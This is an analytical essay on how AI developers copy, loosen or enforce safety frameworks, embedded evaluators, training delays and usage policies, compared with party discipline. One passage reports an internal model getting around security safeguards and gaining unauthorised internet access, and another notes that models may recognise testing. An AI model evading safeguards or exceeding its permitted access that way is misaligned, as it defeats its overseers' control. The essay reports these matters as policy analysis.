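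The companies may not have been reacting to each other. Laws such as SB 53 give companies a reason to keep their promises vague, and that shared pressure could explain some of these changes. Naver was also replacing its whole framework at the time.

Magic and G42 provide a more direct test of whether they were following Anthropic, because only they, of the five smaller developers, had conditions for halting development and so had a comparable commitment to loosen. Zhu's corpus, whose latest documents date from July 2026, contains no revised framework from either company. Amazon, Cohere and NVIDIA had also not revised theirs, and OpenAI had kept its April 2025 framework, though it published a separate governance document in May 2026.

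Magic and G42 may have kept their wording because it required nothing of them, which would be true if their models were far from any threshold. They may also never have regarded Anthropic as their leader. In any case, the developers best placed to follow version 3.0 by weakening their own commitments did not weaken them in writing.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

A developer's framework can also allow it in advance to follow another developer to weaker standards. According to Zhu, OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system "without comparable safeguards". This is narrower than Fortune's summary suggested, because the rival must have weaker safeguards as well as a similarly dangerous model. The clause permits but does not require OpenAI to loosen its rules, and OpenAI disclosed the change in its list of revisions.

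In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a related provision that lets it consider "marginal risk" in release decisions, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from a rival's unprotected model, a second such model gives them little extra help. Meta's old test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat worked much the same way.

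This reasoning makes sense for a single decision about misuse, because attackers can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards, but its effects are worse when several developers apply it. Suppose three developers each block 95% of dangerous requests, and a newcomer releases an equally capable model that blocks only 70%. One of the three invokes its clause and drops to 80%. Another, which would act only after two rivals had weaker safeguards, then drops to 75%, and the last may follow. Each can truthfully say that its own change added little risk. But if the newcomer later fixes its model, the other three will have become easier to misuse than they were before.

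In Granovetter's terms, a developer has a threshold of 1 if a single careless release by a rival can trigger the clause that lets it relax its safeguards. A newcomer that ignores safety has a threshold of 0, so it could start a chain of developers relaxing theirs. Such a chain would be less likely to start if the clause required several rivals to have weaker safeguards.

Marginal risk is a poorer guide to accidents. A model that escapes its developer's control is dangerous even if another company has also lost control of one. Each badly controlled model adds another chance of an accident, so a rival's carelessness is a weak reason to relax safeguards against losing control.

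Anthropic's version 3.0 deals with competitors in more detail. It describes three situations, the first two of which concern models capable enough to speed up AI research dramatically:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
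- **All competitors with such models have strong safeguards.** Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay its own work if it has to.
- **One competitor has a much better safeguard.** If Anthropic could match it at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

In the second and third situations, Anthropic commits to following other developers to higher safety standards. But the appendix requires no delay when several labs are close together and at least one has weak safeguards, which is probably the most likely case. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second commitment depends on strong evidence about all competitors,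 so one careless competitor is enough to free Anthropic from it.

Some restraints remain. If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk when the overall danger from AI is high, it has to explain how the comparison with competitors affected its decision. If that comparison plays a major role, the board and the trust that helps govern the company must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also has to admit when its models pose significant risks, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

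OpenAI's clause came ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0 and DeepMind's came five months before, so neither was a response to it. Anthropic may have been adjusting to them, though the reasons it gave concern what competitors do, not how they word their frameworks. The satellite model fits these clauses badly because the three leading labs have each made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do, whereas East Germany's ruling party did not promise to change its programme whenever a satellite party changed its own.

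### Employee-like access for evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) later summarised them. Companies would give outside evaluators the sort of access employees have, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, without waiting for other companies.

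Such access could reveal when a developer complies only on paper. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release isn't enough. Some of the worst dangers may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had a stake in the argument, but an outsider who sees only a finished model can't check whether staff followed the rules while building it.

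OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called it a rare moment of agreement between the major labs. The two companies then carried out their promises differently.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promised that METR would publish its risk assessments, and named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the METR team had six members, who received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings.

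OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI had made them voluntarily, but judged that they did not amount to the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and did not mention Altman's pledge. Anthropic, which also signed the Accord, describes it as a pledge by companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators. This gave OpenAI a lower standard to measure itself against than employee-level access. OpenAI called the agreements a first phase, so it may still provide fuller access.

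Critics also doubted that Anthropic's arrangement was worth matching. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR had too few staff, was too close to the people it would assess, and had only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. METR might still uncover serious problems, as long as Anthropic wants its access to continue.

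The evidence that anyone matched Anthropic's offer concerns OpenAI, another leading lab. It is unclear whether smaller developers did, but there are reasons to expect them to respond more slowly. One comes from Amodei's account of how good practices spread. He says that when recruits join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in it, though he gives no figures. If he is right, the pressure falls mainly on companies that compete for the same recruits, so Naver or Cohere would face less of it than OpenAI.

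Smaller developers may also struggle to find an evaluator. When Anthropic wrote version 3.0, it noted that there were not yet any well-established organisations to carry out outside reviews of its risk reports. METR is now working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and may have little time to work with a company whose models are less dangerous.

### The training delay of 30 November

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights against theft, and Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision.

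As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei described this as a small first step towards preventing AI from improving itself without human guidance. The essay proposed that the law require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and control over the general pace of development.

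Nine months after giving up its promise to pause unilaterally, Anthropic was delaying its work unilaterally. A developer can drop a commitment and still do what it required, and comparing texts, as Zhu does, cannot show this. But Anthropic chose this delay freely and could choose differently for its next model, whereas the old promise was meant to apply even when a pause was inconvenient.

OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic's delay came later and for a different stated reason, so there is little evidence that either company copied the other.

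A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. Lotz treats it as a separate essay, not a reply, and reports no new delay at OpenAI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes two proposals:

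- There should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes compared with people. Altman explained in a statement reported by Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and human abilities grew.
- Developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds.

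OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Downes thought the whole scheme amounted to having no limits. That judgment seems too harsh on the thresholds, which could stop a developer if someone outside the company judged its safeguards. But the first proposal would do little to restrain companies if they could raise the limits whenever they felt more confident.

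The proposal on thresholds closely resembles what Anthropic had, until February, promised to do alone. OpenAI offered it as a starting point for shared standards. It had already called for common measurements and incident reporting in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* that September. Both labs were now asking for everyone to follow stricter rules than the labs had committed to follow alone.

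Some critics think it matters little whether OpenAI matches a six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Amodei considered six weeks very substantial, given how close the competitors are. Both could be right, since a delay that hurts one company's competitive position may still be too short to make the technology much safer.

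In early December it was too soon to tell whether any smaller developer would delay its own training. Many have no comparable training run to postpone. A company that builds its product on Claude would probably receive the next model later, without making any decision about safety.

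## What happens when a developer depends on a leading lab's model?

A company that builds its product on a leading lab's model agrees by contract to follow the lab's safety rules, and the lab can cut off its access if it breaks them. The lab has less leverage if the company can get a comparable model elsewhere. By 2026, several well-known American companies were using Chinese models that no American lab could switch off.

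### What the customer agrees to

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a company may put Claude into products for its customers. The company and its customers must follow Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. The current version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which tracks changes to the document. The company is responsible for everything that happens under its account. If someone sues Anthropic because a user of the company's product broke the policy, the company must defend Anthropic and pay any damages.

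The policy bans some uses, such as developing weapons or breaking into computer systems without permission, and attaches conditions to others. If a lender uses Claude to recommend which loans to approve, a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendations must review each one before the lender acts on it. The lender must tell applicants that AI was involved. It must also tell them if they are talking to a chatbot.

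OpenAI has similar rules. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and credit is one of those areas. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes a customer responsible for anyone who uses the model through the customer's application.

Neither lab's usage rules require the lender to set capability thresholds or test the model for severe risks. Each lab does both under its own safety framework, and the lender's duties concern how people use the product.

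A developer that depends on a leading lab's model has little say over the terms of use. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, or immediately if the law changes. Governments have more room to negotiate, because Anthropic may adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission if it thinks the remaining safeguards are adequate. OpenAI also grants some partners exceptions case by case.

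### From a warning to the loss of access

OpenAI used to review applications built on its models. Until October 2022 developers had to wait for its approval, and the following month it stopped requiring them to register at all. It has since relied mainly on monitoring, which OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for customers, describes for GPT-5:

1. OpenAI classifies each request by risk.
2. If a company's requests repeatedly reach a high level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning.
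3. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI stops the whole company's access to the model.

A company can reduce its risk of losing access to OpenAI's models by attaching an anonymous identifier to each of its users. If one user keeps asking about dangerous biology, for example, OpenAI can then block that user instead of the whole company. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them. It also expects the company to help enforce blocks by stopping blocked users from opening new accounts.

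The monitoring depends partly on OpenAI's safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company rates GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, and it applies extra automated safeguards when customers use any model with either rating. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the user, or the whole organisation if its users have no identifiers. OpenAI admits that this will sometimes catch legitimate security research, and customers can appeal.

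Anthropic describes its own steps more loosely. Under its Usage Policy, it may "warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" access if it suspects a violation. Its commercial terms require it only to make "reasonable efforts" to notify the customer of a suspension, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. In *API Safeguards Tools*, a page of advice, Anthropic recommends that companies assign IDs to their users and suspend repeat offenders themselves.

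Both labs can enforce bans on dangerous requests fairly well, because they can see a request for help with a weapon and refuse it. The duty of human review is much harder to enforce, since neither lab can see whether the lender's staff read Claude's recommendations or simply approve them all. Anthropic can ask a customer for information about its compliance, but a lender could easily cheat by describing a review process that hardly exists.

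OpenAI also encourages the use of safeguards through its *Service terms* (2026), which protect customers against copyright claims over the model's output unless they disabled or ignored the relevant filtering or safety features. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to care about those features even if nobody is monitoring their use.

### Why labs withdraw access

A company called Belo lost its access to Claude, which left 60 employees unable to work as usual. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reported that Anthropic's email referred vaguely to a breach of the usage policy and offered a Google Form as the only way to respond. Belo's Patricio Molina said the lesson was to "never put your eggs in one basket".

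The Belo case shows how quickly a lab can act, but it isn't clear evidence that the lab was enforcing safety rules. Anthropic did not tell Belo which rule it had broken, and the usage policy covers spam, unauthorised reselling and the training of other models as well as weapons. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025. Anthropic can ban accounts for breaking its consumer terms, commercial terms or rules on where it sells, so the total doesn't show how many businesses lost access for endangering anyone.

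Other withdrawals had little to do with how the customer used the model. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply cut the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude with a few days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. That September Anthropic barred companies under Chinese control, even those operating in other countries. It cited legal and security risks, but the ban was based on ownership and applied however carefully a company behaved.

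Commercial and safety reasons are hardest to separate in the rules on training other models. Anthropic's customers may not use Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model. OpenAI has a similar ban and gives the safety reason that training on its outputs "can transfer capabilities without carrying those safeguards over". This danger is real, but the ban covers models meant as alternatives to OpenAI's own, whether or not they have good safeguards. A rule based only on safety would allow competing models with good safeguards and ban any model without them. The ban also keeps followers dependent by closing off one of the cheaper ways to develop their own model.

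A company that keeps every safety rule can still lose access to the model it depends on, because Anthropic's contract also allows suspensions for purely commercial reasons. Anthropic may suspend a customer if continued service would cause "a material increase in the cost" of providing it, and may end the contract with 30 days' notice without stating a reason.

A powerful customer can also punish the lab. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). Most companies that dislike a usage policy can only accept it or leave, but the Pentagon could make other federal contractors wary of using Claude.

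### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the order as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic may have had to withdraw Fable from everyone because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign.

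Companies that had built on these models lost access to them for 19 days without having broken any rule. Anthropic's current terms would give them no remedy, since it can suspend service immediately when the law forbids it to supply a customer, and it owes nothing for the resulting losses. The damage to each company would have depended on what else it could use. A company whose product worked almost as well on an older Claude model could switch to that, but one that needed Fable's abilities had to find another supplier or wait. A company in the middle of a product launch might not have had time to do either.

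OpenAI's customers soon had a milder version of the same problem. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI objected to this as a long-term arrangement but complied. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) concludes from this that the government was not singling out Anthropic. A developer outside the vetted group had to wait for GPT-5.6 even if it had followed OpenAI's usage policies.

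The government's reasons are disputed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributed the withdrawal of Fable to security fears. A political motive is also possible, since Anthropic had quarrelled with the Pentagon four months earlier, though the later restriction on OpenAI is some evidence that the government was not only trying to punish Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but objected that it had acted arbitrarily.

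Developers could not easily prepare for another intervention, because the rules were unclear. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a series of case-by-case decisions about individual companies. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finalised a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models in early August but declined to publish it. A follower could read its supplier's usage policy, but not the government's conditions for letting that supplier sell the model.

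### Switching to a model with downloadable weights

A company can escape these risks by using an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The company can then run the model on its own computers, and nobody can withdraw the copy it has. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

In April 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, about their use of Chinese models. Cursor's own Composer 2 model was reportedly built on an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*. In July the chairs also wrote to the food delivery company DoorDash about its use of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to Tomolia (2026) in *House lawmakers are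 pressing DoorDash to explain its use*.

The lender from the earlier example would lose most of its contractual safety duties by making the same move:

| Safeguard | Leading lab's model, used through the lab | Open-weight model on the lender's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on dangerous uses | The lab's usage policy | Any ban in the model's licence |
| Monitoring of requests | The lab | The lender, if it chooses |
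| Blocking dangerous users | The lab and the lender | The lender |
| Human review of loan decisions | The lab's policy and any relevant law | Any relevant law |
| Telling applicants about the AI | The lab's policy and any relevant law | Any relevant law |
| Refusals trained into the model | Stay in place | The lender may be able to train them away |

The loss matters less for some companies than for others. A travel company that uses a model to answer booking questions probably gets few requests about weapons. But a company that offers a capable general-purpose model to the public would have to build its own monitoring or do without it. If it ran the open-weight model through a hosting firm, that firm's rules might replace some of the missing ones.

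The chairs were also worried about the models themselves. Their letter to Airbnb, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), cited tests of DeepSeek's models by the US standards institute NIST and two security firms, Cisco and CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike linked security flaws in code written by DeepSeek's model to politically sensitive terms in the request. All three tests date from 2025 and concern DeepSeek, so they are weak evidence about Kimi K2.6.

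### Price, quality or restrictions?

The chairs' April letters asked for information about the companies' decisions to choose Chinese models, according to Jones (2026) in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. By July the committees had held discussions with both companies, which the House Homeland Security Committee called productive in *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026).

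The chairs accepted in their letter to DoorDash that American companies may use these models for "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization" (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). Their report of 20 November gave much the same reasons (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairs oppose the practice, so they had no obvious reason to make it sound sensible. But they were writing about American companies in general, and DoorDash or Airbnb might have had other reasons.

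Price and quality are therefore the best explanation so far, and there is little sign that any company left to avoid safety rules. "Customization" could include removing a model's refusals, but companies also customise models to suit their own data or to run faster. It is also unclear whether these companies stopped using American models, since they could use a cheap model for routine work and a leading lab's model for the rest.

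The labs' commercial restrictions may have mattered more to Anysphere than their safety rules. Anysphere's Cursor competes with coding tools from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither company lets customers train a competing model on its outputs without permission, and Anysphere could not download Claude or GPT-5.6 to modify them. If it wanted its own model without training one from scratch, an open-weight model was the obvious place to start. This is an inference from the contracts, but it suggests that a lab that protects its business this way can push followers towards models with fewer safety duties.

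Leaving may not end the dependence on American research. In an April 2026 memo, the White House warned that foreign groups, mostly in China, were using proxy accounts to copy the abilities of American models on a large scale. According to the House Select Committee on China, others have publicly accused Moonshot of taking part. If the accusation is true, Cursor's users may be getting some of a leading lab's capabilities without the lab's monitoring or usage policy. OpenAI gives this outcome as its reason for restricting training.

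The American government may also make leaving less attractive. The chairs' November report recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a ban would lower *o*, the value of the outside option in the staying condition, for any company that sells to the government. The chairs also warned that removing the models later would take years. If they are right, companies can find a free model as hard to leave as a leading lab's, even though nobody can take the free one away.

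### A licence without seats

A developer that depends on a leading lab's model most resembles a satellite party in needing permission to operate. An East German party could not operate without permission from the Soviet authorities, and a product built on Claude stops working if Anthropic withdraws access. OpenAI came closer still to a licensing system in November 2026, when it began requiring prior approval for platforms that give other people direct access to its models (*November 2026 Usage Policies update*, 2026). Ordinary applications that use a model for some of their features don't need approval.

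The comparison is weaker here because East Germany's ruling party fixed each satellite party's share of seats, while Anthropic and OpenAI do not decide how many customers a follower gets. They do restrict what it may build, somewhat as the ruling party decided which social groups each satellite could recruit from. Within those limits, the follower can grow as large as customer demand allows, and it can become valuable enough to the lab to bargain over terms.

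Developers can also leave a lab much more easily than East German satellite parties could leave the ruling party, since no other authority could license those parties. Anthropic's customers can end the contract at any time by giving notice, while Anthropic has to give them 30 days' notice. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement is stricter, because a customer that has promised to spend a minimum amount may have to pay the rest when the agreement ends. But that is an ordinary business cost, and the customer can take its staff, its users and most of its software to another supplier.

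Both arrangements include a stronger power above the leader, but it affected followers differently. East Germany's satellite parties became freer to leave once Soviet backing for the ruling party weakened. When the American government acted against Anthropic in June 2026, its followers also lost the models they relied on. Having a second supplier protected followers, but loyalty to Anthropic did not. Each such intervention gives followers another reason to keep a second supplier, and a follower with a working alternative has less to fear when a lab threatens to cut it off for breaking a safety rule.

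## How does this dependence differ from party discipline?

A company that builds on a leading lab's model risks losing access if it breaks the usage policy, much as a member of parliament (MP) risks a career by voting against the party. But the MP belongs to the party, can help choose its leader and usually votes in public. The company has no say in who runs the lab, may compete with it, and does most of its safety work in private. Unhappy MPs often rebel openly and stay in the party, whereas an unhappy developer is more likely to leave or to comply only formally.

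### How parties keep their own members in line

*Party Discipline and Parliamentary Politics* (Kam, 2009), a study of MPs in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, uses "discipline" only for unity that leaders achieve through rewards or punishments. A united vote therefore does not by itself show that a party is disciplined. *Party Discipline and Parliamentary Government* (Bowler, Farrell and Katz, 1999), an edited collection, also distinguishes unity that leaders enforce from unity that comes from shared views.

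Whips, the MPs who manage a party's votes, tell their colleagues how to vote and check whether they did. In Britain, officials tick off each MP's name at the door of a voting lobby, so anyone can find out who rebelled. New Zealand's parliament gave whips more power in 1996 by letting them vote on behalf of all their party's MPs. An MP who wants to vote differently has to take back their own vote first. Sometimes leaders allow a free vote, in which MPs may vote as they like.

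The main reward party leaders can offer is a ministerial post, which gives ambitious MPs a reason to stay loyal. This stops working once an MP can rise no further, but Kam's *Conclusion* (2009) reports that dissent does not necessarily surge then. Leaders can still punish dissent, though this hurts them too. Kam thinks the larger reason MPs stay loyal at this stage is that, after long service, they have come to believe in party loyalty.

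Parties also decide who may stand for election under their name. According to *Achieving party unity* (van Vonno, 2016), researchers expect more unity where a small central group makes this choice, because MPs have more reason to obey the leadership when it, rather than local supporters, selects candidates. As a last resort, leaders can expel a rebel, which makes the party look more united because the remaining members agree more. A list of the developers that still use a leading lab's rules could mislead in the same way, because it leaves out those that have stopped using them.

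A confidence vote puts the government's survival at stake, not just one policy. In 1993 some of John Major's Conservative MPs helped defeat the British government over the Social Chapter, the part of the European Union's Maastricht Treaty on workers' rights. Major called a confidence vote on the issue the next day, and the rebels backed the government. Presidents do not depend on the legislature's confidence in this way, which may be why American parties have been less united than European ones. By one measure, unity in the US House of Representatives between 1954 and 1978 averaged 64% for Republicans and 69% for Democrats, lower than in any European parliament in the comparison.

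Even strong party leaders sometimes lose votes. In November 2005, 49 Labour MPs joined the opposition to defeat Tony Blair's plan to let police hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge, despite his majority of 65. In the 1950s a British MP voted against their own party in fewer than one vote in fifty, but by the 1970s it was almost one in five. This may be because governments had stopped resigning when they lost an ordinary vote, so a rebellion no longer threatened to bring down the rebels' own side. That would mean that *L* in the staying condition, the loss a rebel risked, had fallen. Kam cautions that too much else changed at the same time to be sure.

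### Control from outside

A satellite party also has to discipline its own members, but its leaders take direction from another organisation. East Germany's ruling party, the SED, approved the satellite CDU's appointments and policies, and the CDU's leaders then had to get their members to accept them. This arrangement could fail when the satellite's leaders stopped following the ruling party, as in Poland, or when members stopped following their own leaders, as in the East German CDU.

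Members of an ordinary party can pressure the person who gives the orders. In November 2002 the British Conservative leader, Iain Duncan Smith, told Conservative MPs to oppose a bill that would let same-sex couples adopt. Some refused, and Duncan Smith partly gave way by letting them stay away from the vote. Kam cites this to show how dissent can destabilise a leader. The East German CDU's members could eventually replace their own chairman but never had a vote on who led the SED.

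Backbenchers can change policy as well. In February 2004, thirty of Canada's governing Liberals voted for an opposition motion against joining an American missile defence system. The government survived that vote easily. A year later it had lost its majority and could not risk another rebellion, so Prime Minister Paul Martin turned the Americans down. Satellite parties had this influence only when the dominant party needed their votes, as it did in Poland in 1989.

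A leading lab's control over its customers also has two stages. Anthropic can require a lender to have a qualified person review every loan recommendation, but it cannot promote, train or dismiss the lender's staff, so it depends on the lender's managers to make them do the reviews. The rule may therefore fail even if the executives who signed the contract intend to follow it.

### Do members obey, or do they agree?

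Nearly all of a party's members may vote the same way only because people with similar opinions join the same party. In *Where's the Party?*, Krehbiel (1993) argued that party behaviour is significant only if it is independent of members' preferences. Krehbiel tested this on the US Congress of 1985–86 by looking at who was appointed to standing committees and to the conferences that settle differences between House and Senate bills. After allowing for members' preferences and some other influences, Krehbiel rarely found that party had a positive effect.

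This result covers two kinds of appointment in one Congress, in a country where party leaders are fairly weak. Kam's handbook chapter *Party Discipline*, however, argues that leaders in parliamentary systems have the means to enforce unity when members disagree. Major's confidence vote is a good example. The rebels' opinion of the Social Chapter can hardly have changed overnight, so their second vote must have had more to do with the threat to the government.

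Krehbiel's method may also hide some of a party's influence. If a party chooses candidates who already agree with it, or if years of membership change what MPs believe, controlling for their preferences removes part of the party's effect. But this objection makes obedience harder to find, since such MPs will vote with the party even without pressure.

Some congressional scholars try to separate party pressure from members' own views by comparing lopsided votes with close ones. Leaders have little reason to press anyone when the result is certain, so lopsided votes better reflect what members think. If members move towards their party's position on close votes, pressure is a likely cause. The method is open to dispute, because close votes may also concern different subjects.

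MPs may also follow their party because they know little about a subject and trust a colleague who specialises in it. This deference is neither obedience nor real agreement. A developer that has no biosecurity specialists and copies OpenAI's biological threshold is probably deferring in much the same way.

Krehbiel's finding about Congress may not apply to other legislatures, let alone to companies, but his standard of evidence applies to both. A developer obeys a leading lab only when it keeps a rule it would otherwise drop, or drops one it would otherwise keep.

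### What obedience would look like

Suppose a developer would test its models every 12 months if left to itself, and a leading lab tests every 6. If the developer adopts the lab's interval, the lab has shortened the developer's interval by 6 months. If the developer would have chosen 6 months anyway, its framework would read the same, but the lab would have had no effect.

Let *p* be the interval the developer would choose alone, *l* the leading lab's and *r* the one it really uses. The lab's influence is then

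(*p* − *r*) / (*p* − *l*)

A developer that would have chosen to test every 12 months but tests every 8 has moved (12 − 8) / (12 − 6), or two-thirds of the way, toward the leading lab's 6-month interval. When the developer's own preference *p* equals the leading lab's standard *l*, the formula divides by zero, so we cannot infer any influence from how similar the two frameworks are.

Outsiders can see *l* and sometimes *r*, but rarely *p*. They can learn something about *p* when following a rule would put the developer at a disadvantage. For example, if a developer's test result crosses a threshold adopted from the leading lab just after a rival has released a similar model, the developer has a strong reason to ignore the result. If it delays its release anyway, and records show that its managers would have gone ahead without the rule, that is good evidence that the rule had an effect. Similarly,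 a close vote is better evidence of party discipline than a lopsided one.

Researchers could learn even more by watching a follower after the pressure has gone, as in a free vote. Suppose the lender switches from Claude to an open-weight model, and no law requires it to have people review its loan recommendations. If the reviews soon stop, the lender was probably doing them because Anthropic required it to. If they continue, the lender may have wanted them all along or may have got used to them, as long-serving MPs get used to loyalty. Comparing several such companies with others that stayed with Claude would help rule out a general change in the lending business as the cause.

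Another test is how other developers respond when the leader changes its rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. If another developer soon made the same changes without giving its own reasons, it would probably be following Anthropic. It might do so only because it trusts Anthropic's experts, so showing obedience would also require identifying a reward or punishment.

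The known cases of copying do not meet this standard. Naver borrowed a test interval that probably came from Google DeepMind, but DeepMind had no obvious way to punish Naver for dropping it. Magic and G42 kept their conditions for halting development after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, so they were not obeying Anthropic's current policy.

### Members, satellites and developers compared

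| | Party member | Satellite party | Developer with a copied framework | Developer on a leader's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives orders? | The party's leaders, through whips | The dominant party, through the satellite's leaders | Nobody | The leading lab, through its terms |
| Can others see its conduct? | Usually, when it votes | The dominant party can see most of it | They can see the text but little of the testing | The lab sees requests to the model but not what the customer does with the answers |
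| Who punishes it, and how? | Leaders withhold promotion, refuse to reselect the member or expel them | The dominant party removes leaders and withholds posts; the state may arrest people | Perhaps a regulator or a customer | The lab blocks users or ends access |
| Do leader and follower compete? | For posts, but they fight elections together | Not for power | Often | Sometimes |
| How easy is exit? | Easy, but it often ends a career | Dangerous while the dominant party is strong | Easy | Depends on whether another model is good enough |

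When a leading lab loosens its rules, a developer that copied its framework can miss the change. A developer that uses the lab's model gets part of the change automatically, because the lab can relax its monitoring for all its customers at once. Companies that depend on a lab's model are therefore likely to follow it to looser standards faster than companies that copied its framework.

The labs also have fewer rewards to offer than party leaders. They might give a favoured customer lower prices, early access to a new model or an exception to a rule, but they can't offer it a career. They depend more on punishment, and cutting off a paying customer costs them revenue, so they may be more patient with large customers than with small ones. A company that can change suppliers when its contract ends also has less time than an MP to develop a habit of loyalty. This strengthens the prediction that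 followers will respond mainly to their current alternatives.

An MP and a party leader share an interest in the party's reputation. Kam's chapter *The cost of dissent to the party* explains that rebels can win recognition and votes for themselves while harming their colleagues. Across the parties in Kam's study, each extra percentage point of parliamentary votes with at least one rebel was associated with a loss of about 0.2% in the party's share at the next election. This may be because MPs rebel when their party is already unpopular. Even so, a leader who believes that rebellion loses elections has a strong reason to prevent it.

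A leading lab has much less reason to make sure a competitor carries out a framework it has copied. The lab might even gain customers if the competitor's safeguards proved poor. It still has some interest in the competitor's safety, because a serious accident at one company could bring stricter regulation for all of them. But the lab would have to pay for any supervision itself, and antitrust law may limit how far competitors can police each other.

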